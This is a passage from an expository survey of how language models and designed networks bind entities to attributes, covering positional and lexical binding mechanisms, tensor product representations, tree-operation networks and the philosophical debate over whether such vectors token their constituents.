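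The positional mechanism distinguishes neighbouring candidates less well as its curve widens (larger σ). With σ = 0.5, a neighbouring candidate gets only 14% of the positional score of the right one. With σ = 3, it gets 95%, so position barely separates them. The fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end. When neither the lexical nor the reflexive mechanism determined the answer, the model's choices clustered around the position the positional mechanism indicated.

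The blur may occur because the order codes lie close together on a continuous scale. Feng and Steinhardt had found that a model confuses pairs whose tags are too similar, even though it accepts many new tags made by combining existing ones. The first and last items have neighbours on only one side, which may make them easier to distinguish.

For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the probabilities predicted by the full formula had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A purely positional account with one sharp peak scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every candidate the same probability. Keeping all three mechanisms but replacing the bell curve with a sharp peak scored 0.85.

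The experimenters also put unrelated sentences between the pairs. As the text grew, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, there was almost no usable positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

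The lexical mechanism also makes direct binding seem less unusual. To find "ale" by searching for "Ann", the model must have stored something about Ann in the vector for "ale". Feng and Steinhardt may have seen so little direct binding outside the multiple-choice task because their main prompts had only two or three pairs, where order alone is enough to tell the pairs apart.

### Matching queries with keys

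Self-attention performs the searches that these accounts require. In each attention head, the current token has a query vector and every token it can attend to has a key vector. The larger the inner product of the query and a key, the more the current token attends to that key's token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find which features make the inner product large.

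Suppose the feature is order. They take the outer product of each query q with the key k of the box in the right place, and average these tables over many prompts. They then subtract the average for boxes in other places:

$$\Delta C = \text{average}(q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}) - \text{average}(q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}).$$

The experimenters shuffled one set of objects and always asked about the same one, so only order distinguished the two averages. Anything that is the same in both conditions cancels out in ΔC, the difference between those averages. They then used standard matrix methods to extract from ΔC the directions in the queries and keys that encode order. They isolated word identity in a similar way, by changing which object the question asked about.

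In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, order usually took up two or three dimensions of a head's queries and keys, and word identity nine or ten. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues then swapped these parts of the keys between the right box and another box. Swapping either part shifted some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both shifted most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The positional and lexical mechanisms therefore have separate codes that work together in the same heads. The researchers could not attribute all of the attention to these two codes, and their method can find only features that the experimenter already knows to look for.

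### Changing who has what

Texts often change a pairing after introducing it. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used prompts along these lines:

"Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Exchange the contents of R and S. What is in Box R now?"

A model could update its record of the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when it needs an answer. In the second case, a question about Box R would first lead the model to R's old tag. The model would then apply the swap, move to S's tag, and retrieve "sock" from its original place in the text.

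The evidence favours the second method. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the answer, without passing through a new record for Box R. The experimenters also copied states from prompts with different pairings. States from the end of the swap sentence had only a limited effect on the box involved, while states from the colon just before the answer affected the answers for all three boxes more strongly and consistently.

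*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) supports this account with probes on Llama-3.1-70B, which found no consistent record of every box's contents at the final token. By contrast, simple probes can recover the whole board from OthelloGPT's hidden states. This may be because OthelloGPT has to predict a legal move at every step and so always needs the current board, while a model reading about boxes doesn't need their contents until it reaches the question.

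Oh and Demberg then identified the attention heads that match attributes to entities. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Small sets of heads also recovered most or all of the accuracy of three other models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where 40 of 1,024 heads reached 84%.

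If the heads match tags, changing the tag in the query should redirect them, and also making the same change to the keys should cancel the effect. In Gemma 2, changing the query switched the most attended pair in 47% of cases. Changing both reduced this to 12%, close to the 6% for a random change. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, changing the query switched the pair in only 6% of cases. Changing the keys did so in 36%, and changing both still did so in 27%. The two models seem to follow the same overall procedure, but simple tag matching describes Gemma's heads better than Llama's. The tests covered only one relevant swap at a time and only objects with one-token names.

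### How models learn to bind

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on programs of 17 lines. Every line but the last assigns a variable either a constant or another variable. Here is a shorter example:

- a = 3
- c = a
- b = 7
- d = c

To find the value of d, the model has to follow the chain from d to c to a to 3. Shortcuts such as choosing the last number in the program would give 7. According to Prakash and colleagues' summary of the result, binding emerged over three phases of training, starting with shallow rules of thumb and ending with a fully systematic method.

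Training on images can also move a model away from shortcuts. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) noticed that models trained on text and images sometimes do better on text-only retrieval than the language models they came from. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% on one such task, compared with 62.6% for the text-only Qwen3-8B.

To find out why, they trained a small transformer on descriptions of coloured shapes. A text might mention a red circle and a green triangle, then label the circle "item a" and the triangle "item b". The model had to identify which item was red. It was perfect with up to eight shapes but averaged only 37.2% accuracy on longer lists. They then trained it with pictures instead of descriptions, and later with a mixture of pictures and text. Its accuracy on long texts rose to 69.5%, even though it had never trained on more than eight shapes.

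In tests using Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position in its last layer. After training on images, it mostly matched words by their content, as in the lexical mechanism. The proposed explanation is that an object's place in a picture has nothing to do with the answer, so counting positions does not help. Probes also recovered more information about a shape's colour at the word for the shape after image training. The text-only model had matched positions without explicitly representing "green circle" as a unit.

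Pictures also produce many more tokens than short descriptions do, and practice with longer inputs could have helped by itself. Adding meaningless tokens to the text raised accuracy from 37.2% to 57.5%, so longer inputs explain only part of the improvement. Combining images with meaningless tokens brought accuracy to 83.6%. In three generations of Qwen models, the versions trained on images also relied more on content relative to position. The ratio of content to position rose from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3, but only from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5. Released models can differ in other parts of their training, so the small transformer is better evidence that images caused the change.

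*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) investigates whether a network's design or its training data leads it to use abstract symbols. Li and Webb trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 to continue patterns of words. After "cat dog cat, sun map", the answer is "sun" because the pattern is ABA. If the first three words are "cat dog dog" instead, the pattern is ABB and the answer is "map". A and B work like roles that any word can fill.

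A network could learn this as statistics about particular words or as a code for A and B that applies to all words. To test for such a code, the experimenters averaged the states at the third word for each pattern. They then subtracted one average from a new prompt's state and added the other. The "flip rate" is the share of prompts on which the network then follows the opposite pattern. A high rate shows that the same change works for many words.

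The flip rate rose with more varied training data, from near 0% with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. With plenty of examples but a vocabulary of only 100 words, the rate was 5% for networks that learned two patterns and 95% for those that learned ten.

Li and Webb restricted some words to role A and others to role B during training. Networks trained without this restriction had a flip rate of 98%. When the restriction applied to every word, the rate was near 0%, although the networks still answered almost perfectly on prompts like those in training. They could therefore perform well on such prompts without a general code for roles. In networks with a small vocabulary, the shortcut of relying on each word's usual role failed when the experimenters reversed those roles.

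The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb separately changed three features of the transformer that might help it process symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or above. Even a multi-layer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to train.

They found a similar pattern when they tested binding itself. In sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to output "tall". Swapping the binding IDs changed the answer in 100% of cases when every word could be either an entity or an attribute. The figure fell to 44% when each word was always one or the other during training. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five words, but close to 100% with larger ones. The multi-layer perceptron again reached 100%.

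Li and Webb leave open how a multi-layer perceptron implements binding. The perceptron has no separate token vectors and no attention to match their tags, so adding tags to words cannot be the whole mechanism. Its single hidden vector starts with a separate block of numbers for each word. The network might keep the words apart in those blocks or combine them in a code more like a tensor product.

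## Building role-filler structure into networks

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks, and some researchers still use them for that. They build the binding operation into a network before training and let the network learn which roles to use, instead of searching a trained network for roles and fillers.

### Neurocompositional computing

In *Neurocompositional computing*, Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) start from what they call the Central Paradox of Cognition. The brain is a neural network, which works with continuously varying quantities, yet for centuries people have successfully described thought as the processing of discrete symbols in structures. The mind therefore seems to be two very different kinds of computer at once.

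They propose that human-level intelligence has to satisfy two principles together. Under the Compositionality Principle, a system encodes complex information in structures made of simpler parts, and processes the whole by combining the results for the parts. Someone who knows "lock" and "-able" can therefore understand "lockable". Under the Continuity Principle, encodings can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so what a network learns about "lock" carries over to "fasten", whose vector is nearby. In the last century, symbolic programs followed only the Compositionality Principle, and most neural networks followed only the Continuity Principle.

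Smolensky and colleagues argue that a single representation can need both symbolic and neural properties, so connecting a symbolic program to a separate neural network may not be enough. In the French phrase "petit ami", for example, the "t" pronounced between the two words belongs partly to the end of the first and partly to the start of the second. A TPR can express this by binding "t" to a role vector halfway between the vectors for those two positions.

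On this account, ordinary transformers are first-generation neurocompositional systems. Self-attention links tokens in a kind of graph, but the links only direct the flow of information within a layer, and later layers receive no explicit record of them. Second-generation systems encode this structure in their hidden states as TPRs.

Smolensky and colleagues compared the generations of networks by training them to copy lists of five digits. They left out of training every list with a 1 in first place, a 2 in second place, and so on. They trained 100 instances of each network and counted how many could then copy every possible list. None of the recurrent networks could. Given 3 9 7 4 7, one might output 3 9 4 7 7, moving the 4 out of fourth place, where it never appeared in training. Even on this very simple task, only about a third of the ordinary transformers succeeded, compared with just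 over two thirds of the transformers with built-in TPRs.

### Binding inside attention

The network with built-in TPRs was a version of the TP-Transformer, which Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, had designed for mathematics problems. Each of its attention heads works as follows:

1. The head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token, as in any transformer. It also computes a role vector r from the hidden state of the token that issues the query.
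2. It compares the query with all the keys and adds up the values, giving more weight to better matches. The result, v, is the filler.
3. It binds the filler to the role by multiplying v and r number by number.
4. A linear map adjusts the product, and the layer adds up the results from all its heads.

Only the role vector and the multiplication are new. The full outer product would have required too much computing power, so the multiplication is elementwise, which keeps only the diagonal of the outer product.

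Schlag and colleagues explain the purpose with the expressions (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b). Suppose that in a very simple transformer, each numerator's token collects its denominator's vector, and a later token adds up what both numerators hold. If b is (1, 2) and d is (3, 1), the sum is (4, 3) for both expressions, so it doesn't show which denominator belongs to which numerator. The sums differ if each numerator's token first multiplies its denominator's vector, element by element, by its own role vector. With role vectors (1, 2) for a and (2, 1) for c, the sum is (1, 4) + (6, 1) = (7, 5) for (a/b)/(c/d) and (3, 2) + (2, 2) = (5, 4) for (a/d)/(c/b).

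The example leaves out a real transformer's other attention heads and non-linear steps, which could also separate the two cases. It therefore shows that binding is convenient, but not that a transformer needs it built in.

Schlag and colleagues trained the network on 120 million problems of 56 types, such as factoring polynomials. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right. The table shows accuracy in per cent on new problems of the same kinds and on problems that test extrapolation.

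| Network | Weights (millions) | Same kinds | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 44.2 | 79.5 | 53.3 |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 | 81.9 | 54.7 |
| TP-Transformer, slightly smaller | 43.0 | 80.5 | 52.0 |
| TP-Transformer, much smaller | 30.0 | 79.0 | 54.7 |

The full network set a record, but it also had more weights than the ordinary transformer. A version about the same size as the ordinary transformer scored one point higher on familiar problems and a little over one point lower on extrapolation. The smallest version is better evidence for binding, because it nearly matched the ordinary transformer with 32% fewer weights.

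The learned roles were partly interpretable. When Schlag and colleagues sorted one head's role vectors into 20 clusters, digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different clusters. In a fraction of fractions, the denominator of the denominator got a numerator's role. This matches the arithmetic, since (a/b)/(c/d) equals (a × d)/(b × c), though nobody had given the network that rule. The researchers did not edit the roles to check whether the answers depended on them.

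A network with a binding operation must still identify the roles and fillers in an input. *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) gives each layer a small dictionary of role vectors to mix, which encourages tokens to share roles. However, *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (2024) found that most networks based on tensor product representations have difficulty separating unseen data into roles and fillers.

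### Operations on trees

The Differentiable Tree Machine also builds in the operations that act on the structure. *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023) stores binary trees as TPRs, with a role vector for every position. The machine has three operations: take the left branch, take the right branch, and join two trees under a new root.

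For example, the tree with "cats" on the left and "dogs" on the right is

$$T = \text{cats} \otimes r_{left} + \text{dogs} \otimes r_{right}.$$

Taking the left branch applies a fixed matrix that turns $r_{left}$ into $r_{root}$ and removes $r_{right}$, which leaves "cats" as a tree by itself. Taking both branches and joining them in the opposite order gives

$$\text{dogs} \otimes r_{left} + \text{cats} \otimes r_{right}.$$

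The matrices change only the roles, so the same steps swap any two words, including new ones.

A small transformer chooses the operation and the trees at each step. Early in training it uses weighted blends of all the options, so the usual training methods can adjust its choices gradually. The blends later become nearly discrete. Forcing discrete choices from the start reduced accuracy to below 10%.

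Soulos and colleagues tested the machine on translating between active sentences and logical formulas. It scored 100% on sentences with new adjectives and on sentences with longer strings of adjectives than in training, while an ordinary transformer scored 0% on both. Two other networks designed for trees also failed on the new adjectives and reached at most 10% on the longer strings, so representing trees was not enough for a network to generalize to these sentences.

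In a further test, the machine had to learn the matrices for the three operations. It still scored 99% on new adjectives but only 35% on new structures. A likely reason is that a learned matrix gets no useful training for tree positions that are always empty in the training data. So explicit roles and fillers do not guarantee that a network will handle new structures. The operations must also extend to them. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also builds operations into attention. Each head finds objects that match a role-filler query, extracts a property such as colour, and binds it to a new role.

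The original tree machine accepted only trees and needed a great deal of memory. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, cut its parameters from 72 million to 1 million and adapted it to sequences. They tested it on SCAN, the artificial command language used in the ROLE experiments. These are the best accuracies from five runs, in per cent:

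| Network | Like training | New word | Longer outputs | New template | New mixture of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 | 0 | 7 | 100 | 2 |
| Tree machine, parsed outputs | 100 | 99 | 75 | 95 | 3 |
| Tree machine, unparsed outputs | 100 | 98 | 6 | 98 | 0 |

The "new mixture" test uses the same words as training at the same rates but makes their combinations as different as possible. The tree machine failed this test almost as badly as the transformer, and it handled longer outputs well only when a hand-written parser supplied their tree structure. On GeoQuery, a set of about 500 human-written questions about geography, the tree machine scored 73% on the standard test and 20% on new templates, while the ordinary transformer scored 88% and 79%.

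### A symbolic program in transformer weights

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, also built a network by design, but to answer the theoretical question of how a transformer could manipulate symbols at all. Critics had long argued that neural networks were unsuited to this, yet language models can follow a symbolic pattern from a single example in the prompt. Shown that "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", a model can convert "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" in the same way.

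They wrote a program of simple condition-action rules and a compiler that turns it into the weights of a modified transformer. The network's hidden states have a separate block of numbers for each variable, such as which slot of the pattern a word belongs to, so variables work like roles and their values like fillers. To check a rule's condition, attention matches a token's query to keys with the required values. The value vector it retrieves then implements the rule's action by setting new values in the token's state.

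In the example, the network labels "the program" and "a compiler" as the contents of two slots, finds the matching slots in the new sentence, and copies their contents in the order the pattern requires. It uses no knowledge of English, so it works equally well on random strings. The researchers also proved that the programming language can express any computation a computer can perform.

The network differs from a standard language model because each attention head selects a single token and there are no feed-forward layers. More importantly, it was not trained. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their results concern what a transformer can compute, not what it can learn, and they leave to later work the question of whether trained models use the same method. Work on binding has since found that trained models do match queries with keys to retrieve words, but they use a mixture of mechanisms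 and match much less precisely.

### Compositional states without compositional generalisation

Even if ordinary networks develop role-filler states by themselves, there is still a reason to build such states in. Those networks have often done badly on new combinations, where shared roles and fillers should help. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) calls a network behaviourally systematic if it handles new combinations correctly, and representationally systematic if its internal states have the right structure.

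A transformer scored 7% on longer SCAN outputs, and transformers also did poorly on COGS, a 2020 test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), transformers originally scored 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence but only 16% to 35% on new ones. For instance, a network trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word was an object.

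Pretrained language models do much better on COGS. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion on each task. Both models scored 81% to 84% on COGS but 12% to 23% on longer SCAN outputs, depending on the training method. Rewarding correct final answers worked better than training the models to imitate correct outputs token by token.

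Neither score shows what the strongest current models can do, since these two models are small and date from 2024. The COGS score is hard to interpret because a pretrained model's training data probably contained many sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, so the combination is no longer new to it. SCAN marks a whole output wrong for a single error. In the best Llama run, about 92% of the positions in the output had the right pattern, but only 23% of the outputs were completely correct.

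McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network's states may be compositional only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older model that stores one vector per word in a table. Nothing in the table's design makes "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equal "queen", so any such relation must come from training. If the training text had never contained "queen", its vector would have stayed arbitrary and the sum would not have matched it, even though the other vectors would still have formed a regular pattern.

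This could explain why their fitted formulas predicted withheld pairs, since those pairs could have appeared in the networks' own training. But McCoy and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, and a transformer computes its states rather than looking them up in a table. One could test the explanation by withholding a pair from the network's training and comparing the state it produces for that pair with the formula's prediction. If the state matched but the answer was wrong, the problem would be in how the network uses its states. The tree machine's failure with learned matrices shows that this can happen, since its trees were TPRs by design.

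### Whether to build structure in

The best argument for explicit structure is that it can help a network learn from fewer examples. On digit lists with only familiar pairs, the transformer with built-in TPRs reached perfect accuracy with about a tenth as many examples as the other networks. Built-in operations can also let a network apply a rule to words that weren't in its training data, and known roles make its states easier to inspect and edit. Such systems can be almost perfect when they have the right rules. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% accuracy on SCAN for a model that learned from random grammars and was given SCAN's grammar as a specification.

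But a designer has to know the right rules. The rules for SCAN fit on a page, but Smolensky and colleagues acknowledge that decades of attempts to reduce natural language to rules have not captured its richness. The tree machine's poor results on GeoQuery fit this pattern, although 500 examples may have been too few. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) adds that methods with near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS need either extra training data or drastic design changes that nobody has shown to work beyond such tests.

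General language models have become strong at language, mathematics and code without these changes. Varied training data may provide some of the same benefit, as it did in Li and Webb's experiments, where networks of several designs learned role codes that worked for any word. The 2024 comparison of tree machines and transformers left out models with extensive pretraining to isolate the effect of the design. It therefore supports building explicit structure into small networks that learn a rule-governed task from scratch, but gives little reason to expect the same benefit in a model already trained on a large part of the internet.

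## When a constituent counts as tokened

Even when engineers build tensor products into a network, philosophers disagree about whether the resulting vectors have constituents. In the worked example, the vector for "cats chase dogs", written as a list, is (4, 3, 3, 1). Neither the vector for "cats", (1, 2), nor its binding to the subject role, (1, 0, 2, 0), appears in that list. A simple calculation recovers both, but a constituent can be recoverable without being tokened.

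### Fodor and McLaughlin's argument

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, a paper first published in 1990, argued that tensor products cannot explain why thought is systematic. Their argument has four steps:

1. One expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is tokened whenever the other is. "Cats" is a classical constituent of the written sentence "cats chase dogs" because nobody can write the sentence without writing the word.
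2. Only something that is tokened can have effects.
3. A network that tokens a tensor product representation (TPR) tokens the sum. It does not have to token the vectors that add up to it.
4. The constituents of a TPR therefore have no effects, so they cannot explain why anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".

According to Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997), Fodor and McLaughlin were willing to grant that TPRs have constituents "in an extended sense", but they accused Smolensky of confusing having a structure with representing one. The word "France", for example, represents a country with many regions, but no part of the word represents a region.

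Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, defends the argument by examining the operations a network performs. The basic operation multiplies a whole vector by a matrix of connection strengths. Each elementary step in that operation multiplies one unit's activity by one connection strength, so no step takes a constituent as its input.

The worked example shows what is at stake. A network can turn "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats" with a single matrix that exchanges the two role vectors:

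$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The same matrix works for any two nouns, and no step unbinds the nouns and binds them again. In this example, the second column of each table is the vector for the object noun. With other role vectors, neither noun's vector has to appear in the tables, and a matrix could still exchange the roles. On Fodor and McLaughlin's view, the nouns would then do nothing. Their opponents can reply that the operation responds to the sentence's structure, because it exchanges the roles and leaves the fillers unchanged.

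The argument needs the claim that a process cannot respond to a representation's structure unless the parts are tokened. This is stronger than the second step, which sounds safe because something that does not occur cannot cause anything. Aydede points out that the stronger claim is empirical rather than a truth of logic, and Fodor and McLaughlin support it mainly by asking how else such a process could work.

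### Rewriting sentences without unpacking them

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, answered that question with an experiment first published in 1990. It used a recursive auto-associative memory, a kind of network designed by Jordan Pollack that learns to compress the branches of a tree into one vector and recover them from it. Chalmers's version had 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. The network learned to reproduce its input, which was three vectors of 13 numbers, one for each branch. The input had to pass through the hidden units, so their 13 activities became a code for all three branches. This code is as long as the vector for one word, so it can be a branch of a larger tree.

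The sentences were of the form "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John". With five possible words in each of three positions, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. Chalmers trained the memory on all 250 until it could encode and decode every one.

A second network, with three layers of 13 units each, then learned to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive. After it trained on 75 pairs, its output decoded to the correct passive for each of the other 50 active sentences. A network trained in the opposite direction also scored 100%.

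Chalmers argues that the network must have responded to the structure of the new sentences, because a lookup table would have done no better than chance on them. The network went directly from one compressed code to the other, without first extracting the names and the verb as a classical program would.

The result is a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin's claim, but on a very small task. Only the second network had to generalise, because the memory had already been trained on every sentence. When the memory was trained on only a sample, it performed less well on the rest. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to the choice of word vectors and reports 100% generalisation on the original sentences. Accuracy also does not show what the second network's hidden units do. They might partly separate the names from the verb, in which case the network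 would do some unpacking after all.

### Chords, recordings and levels

Smolensky suggested that the parts of a sum can have their own effects, as the notes of a chord do. The chord's sound wave is the sum of the notes' waves, yet a listener can pick out each note. Tetzlaff replies that the notes' waves really are all present in the air. A recording of the chord on a single magnetic track has only one pattern, and the patterns that the separate notes would have left are not on the tape. If equipment can recover the notes, that shows only that the tape carries information about them.

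Either comparison might suit a transformer. Each attention head adds its output to the vector at a token. If one head's output represented "France" and another's represented "first pair", the two vectors existed separately before they were added. Tetzlaff considers and rejects the idea that constituents count as causes if they helped to produce the sum. The fitted formulas do not show even that the constituents helped to produce it, because the formulas' term for "cats" as subject may not match any head's output.

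Van Gelder rejected the assumption that only classical constituents can explain systematicity. He described the dispute, in a passage that Aydede quotes, as one between two ways of implementing compositional structure. If general procedures build complex representations and take them apart, they can treat "John" and "Mary" alike, even if neither name's vector occurs in the complex representation.

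Smolensky also argued that constituents belong to a different level of description from the network's exact processing. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) assigns that processing to numerical variables that stand for features finer than everyday concepts. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) calls this a split-level design. In a classical computer, the symbols and rules are enough to predict every step, provided the hardware works. In a split-level network, a description in terms of constituents is incomplete even if every unit works perfectly, because only the equations for the units give the exact behaviour.

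Fodor and McLaughlin answered that lower-level explanations are often more precise, but that this does not make higher-level ones illegitimate. Guarini agrees. But if the constituent level is incomplete, the network does not implement a classical program, because an implementation has to match the program step by step.

### Systematicity as a law

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that systematicity is a law of thought, so a theory must explain why minds have to be systematic. A successful demonstration cannot answer this objection, because an engineer could wire a network that represents "John loves Mary" only if it can also represent "Mary loves John", but could just as easily wire one that represents the first sentence and not the second.

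Guarini replies that this is true of neural networks in general but not of tensor product networks. If such a network has vectors for Jack, Jill and loving, and for the subject, verb and object roles, it can produce "Jill loves Jack" as readily as "Jack loves Jill" by multiplication and addition. Chalmers points out that a brain could be wired differently too. He thinks the relevant question is whether a system would still become systematic if it developed in a different but reasonable environment. In 1993, connectionists had no account of development that could answer this.

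Experiments on training can now address Chalmers's question. An ordinary transformer's design does not require tensor products, so Guarini's reply does not apply to it. In Li and Webb's experiments, networks learned role codes that worked for any word when words appeared in varied roles in the training data, but not when each word always had the same role. Words also appear in varied roles in natural text, which may be enough to satisfy Chalmers. A defender of Fodor and McLaughlin can fairly reply that the data then explain the systematicity as much as the network does.

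The two sides have not reached agreement. *On being systematically connectionist* reported in 1994 that no major classicist had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge, and McLaughlin defended the challenge again in *Systematicity redux* (2009).

### What each test can establish

Researchers who study trained networks do not test for tokening directly. Their methods apply other criteria, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

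- **Decodable:** a probe can recover which filler occupies a role.
- **Sufficient:** a formula built from fillers and roles can replace the state, and the rest of the network still works.
- **Editable:** replacing one role-filler pair changes the output as predicted.
- **Shared:** the same filler and role vectors predict combinations left out of the fit.
- **Operated on:** the network's own processing finds, matches or moves the constituent.

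The table compares these criteria with Harding's three conditions for representation: information, use and the possibility of error.

| Type of test | Criterion it can meet | Harding's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Decodable | Information |
| Compositionality scores | None beyond decodable, since the network never runs on the formula's vectors | Information |
| Replacing the whole state | Sufficient | Information, and use of the state as a whole |
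| Constituent surgery and tag swaps | Editable | Information and use |
| Predicting withheld pairs | Shared | Information, and use if the network runs on the predictions |
| Tracing attention heads and lookbacks | Operated on | Information and use |

Replacing the whole state shows that the formula keeps everything the network needs, but some parts of the formula may be unnecessary. Editing one part is therefore a better test of whether the network uses it. The criteria also do not form a strict hierarchy. GPT-OSS responded correctly to edited numbers even though the formula failed to predict withheld number-position pairs. Conversely, a network could have shared codes that it never uses.

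Harding's condition about error is the hardest to meet. When an edit makes GPT-OSS calculate with an 8 although the prompt contains a 3, its state misrepresents the prompt, but only because the experimenters changed it. A mistake the model made without intervention would be better evidence. For example, one could find a sentence in which GPT-OSS confuses subject and object, check that its state contains the wrong bindings, and correct the answer by editing them. Replacing the whole state cannot provide this evidence, because the experimenters supply the correct roles.

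Even a code that meets all five criteria may not token its constituents. In van Gelder's number code, "not P" is 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944, where the exponent 5 stands for P. Factoring 1944 recovers the constituents, which are enough to rebuild it. If 6 stands for Q, multiplying 1944 by 3 gives 5832, which is 2³ × 3⁶, or "not Q". The same multiplication changes P to Q in second place in any formula, so the code is shared. A machine could also reason with this multiplication without factoring the number. Yet P and Q are not tokened, because 1944 does not contain a 5 and 5832 does not contain a 6.

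Tokening does not guarantee an effect either, since a network could store a perfect copy of a word's vector in units that connect to nothing. Russin and colleagues stress that compositional structure explains a behaviour only if the system uses that structure to produce it. Evidence that a network uses a constituent therefore matters more for explaining behaviour than evidence that the constituent has its own units.

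### One vector, many sums

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector can be written as many different sums. Suppose a second code uses (1, 0) for the subject role and (0, 1) for the object role, with (4, 3) for "foxes" and (3, 1) for "dogs". Then "foxes chase dogs" is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

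which is the table for "cats chase dogs" in the original code. Nothing in the four numbers shows which sentence they represent.

Guarini replies that written sentences have the same problem. "Jack loves Jill" could be divided into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and the division into words is correct only because of how a system uses spaces. A tensor product network likewise has connections that unbind particular roles, and these determine the right decomposition.

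Nobody chose the roles of a trained network, so researchers have to infer them. Their choice is limited because a single set of vectors must fit thousands of states and the rest of the network must respond to edits as the formula predicts, but more than one set can still fit. In the earlier example of four pictures with the codes 3, 5, 6 and 8, the values red = 0, blue = 3, square = 3 and circle = 5 fit perfectly, and so do red = 1, blue = 4, square = 2 and circle = 4. The data determine that changing red to blue adds 3, but not the value of blue alone.

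This ambiguity does not affect edits that replace one filler with another in the same role, because such edits use only the difference between their vectors. But it is a reason to doubt that the fitted vector for "cats" in the subject role is an object researchers have found inside the state.

The TPR formula is also so general that a good fit doesn't show whether constituents are tokened. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the pair CA has the vector (3, 1). Each letter has its own unit, so the code is concatenative. If we replace the two numbers with their sum and difference, we get (4, 2), and neither unit holds a letter. A linear layer can read this code just as accurately, because half the sum of 4 and 2 is 3 and half their difference is 1. The linearly transformed TPR formula fits both codes perfectly. It also covers the other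 common binding methods, whether or not they keep the constituents apart.

Aydede concludes from a different argument that concatenation is not essential to a language of thought. Propositional logic is an abstract system with many possible notations. A notation needs a distinct expression for every formula and a reliable way to recover how each formula was built. Writing symbols side by side is only one way to meet these requirements. If a network's vectors met them and its processing responded to the vectors' structure, Aydede would say that the network had a language of thought. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, also counts tensor product models as having a language of thought, but on the stricter view that complex symbols have other symbols as literal parts.

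### Whether an edit reveals a cause

On one common account of causation, a variable is a cause if changing it, and nothing else, changes the outcome. Constituent surgery seems to meet this standard. The experimenters replace Z with U in third place, and the network's output changes to match.

Whether the edit changes "nothing else" depends on whether the formula has separated the pair from the rest of the state and whether the change works through a route the network normally uses. Evidence from several kinds of edit and from attention heads can make it less likely that the change works through a misleading route.

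A classicist could accept that the edit works and still deny that Z is a cause. On this view, the fact that Z is third in the list affects the output, but the state contains no token of Z that does so. Similarly, a ring's centre of mass lies in the empty space in the middle, yet its location determines whether the ring tips over the edge of a table.

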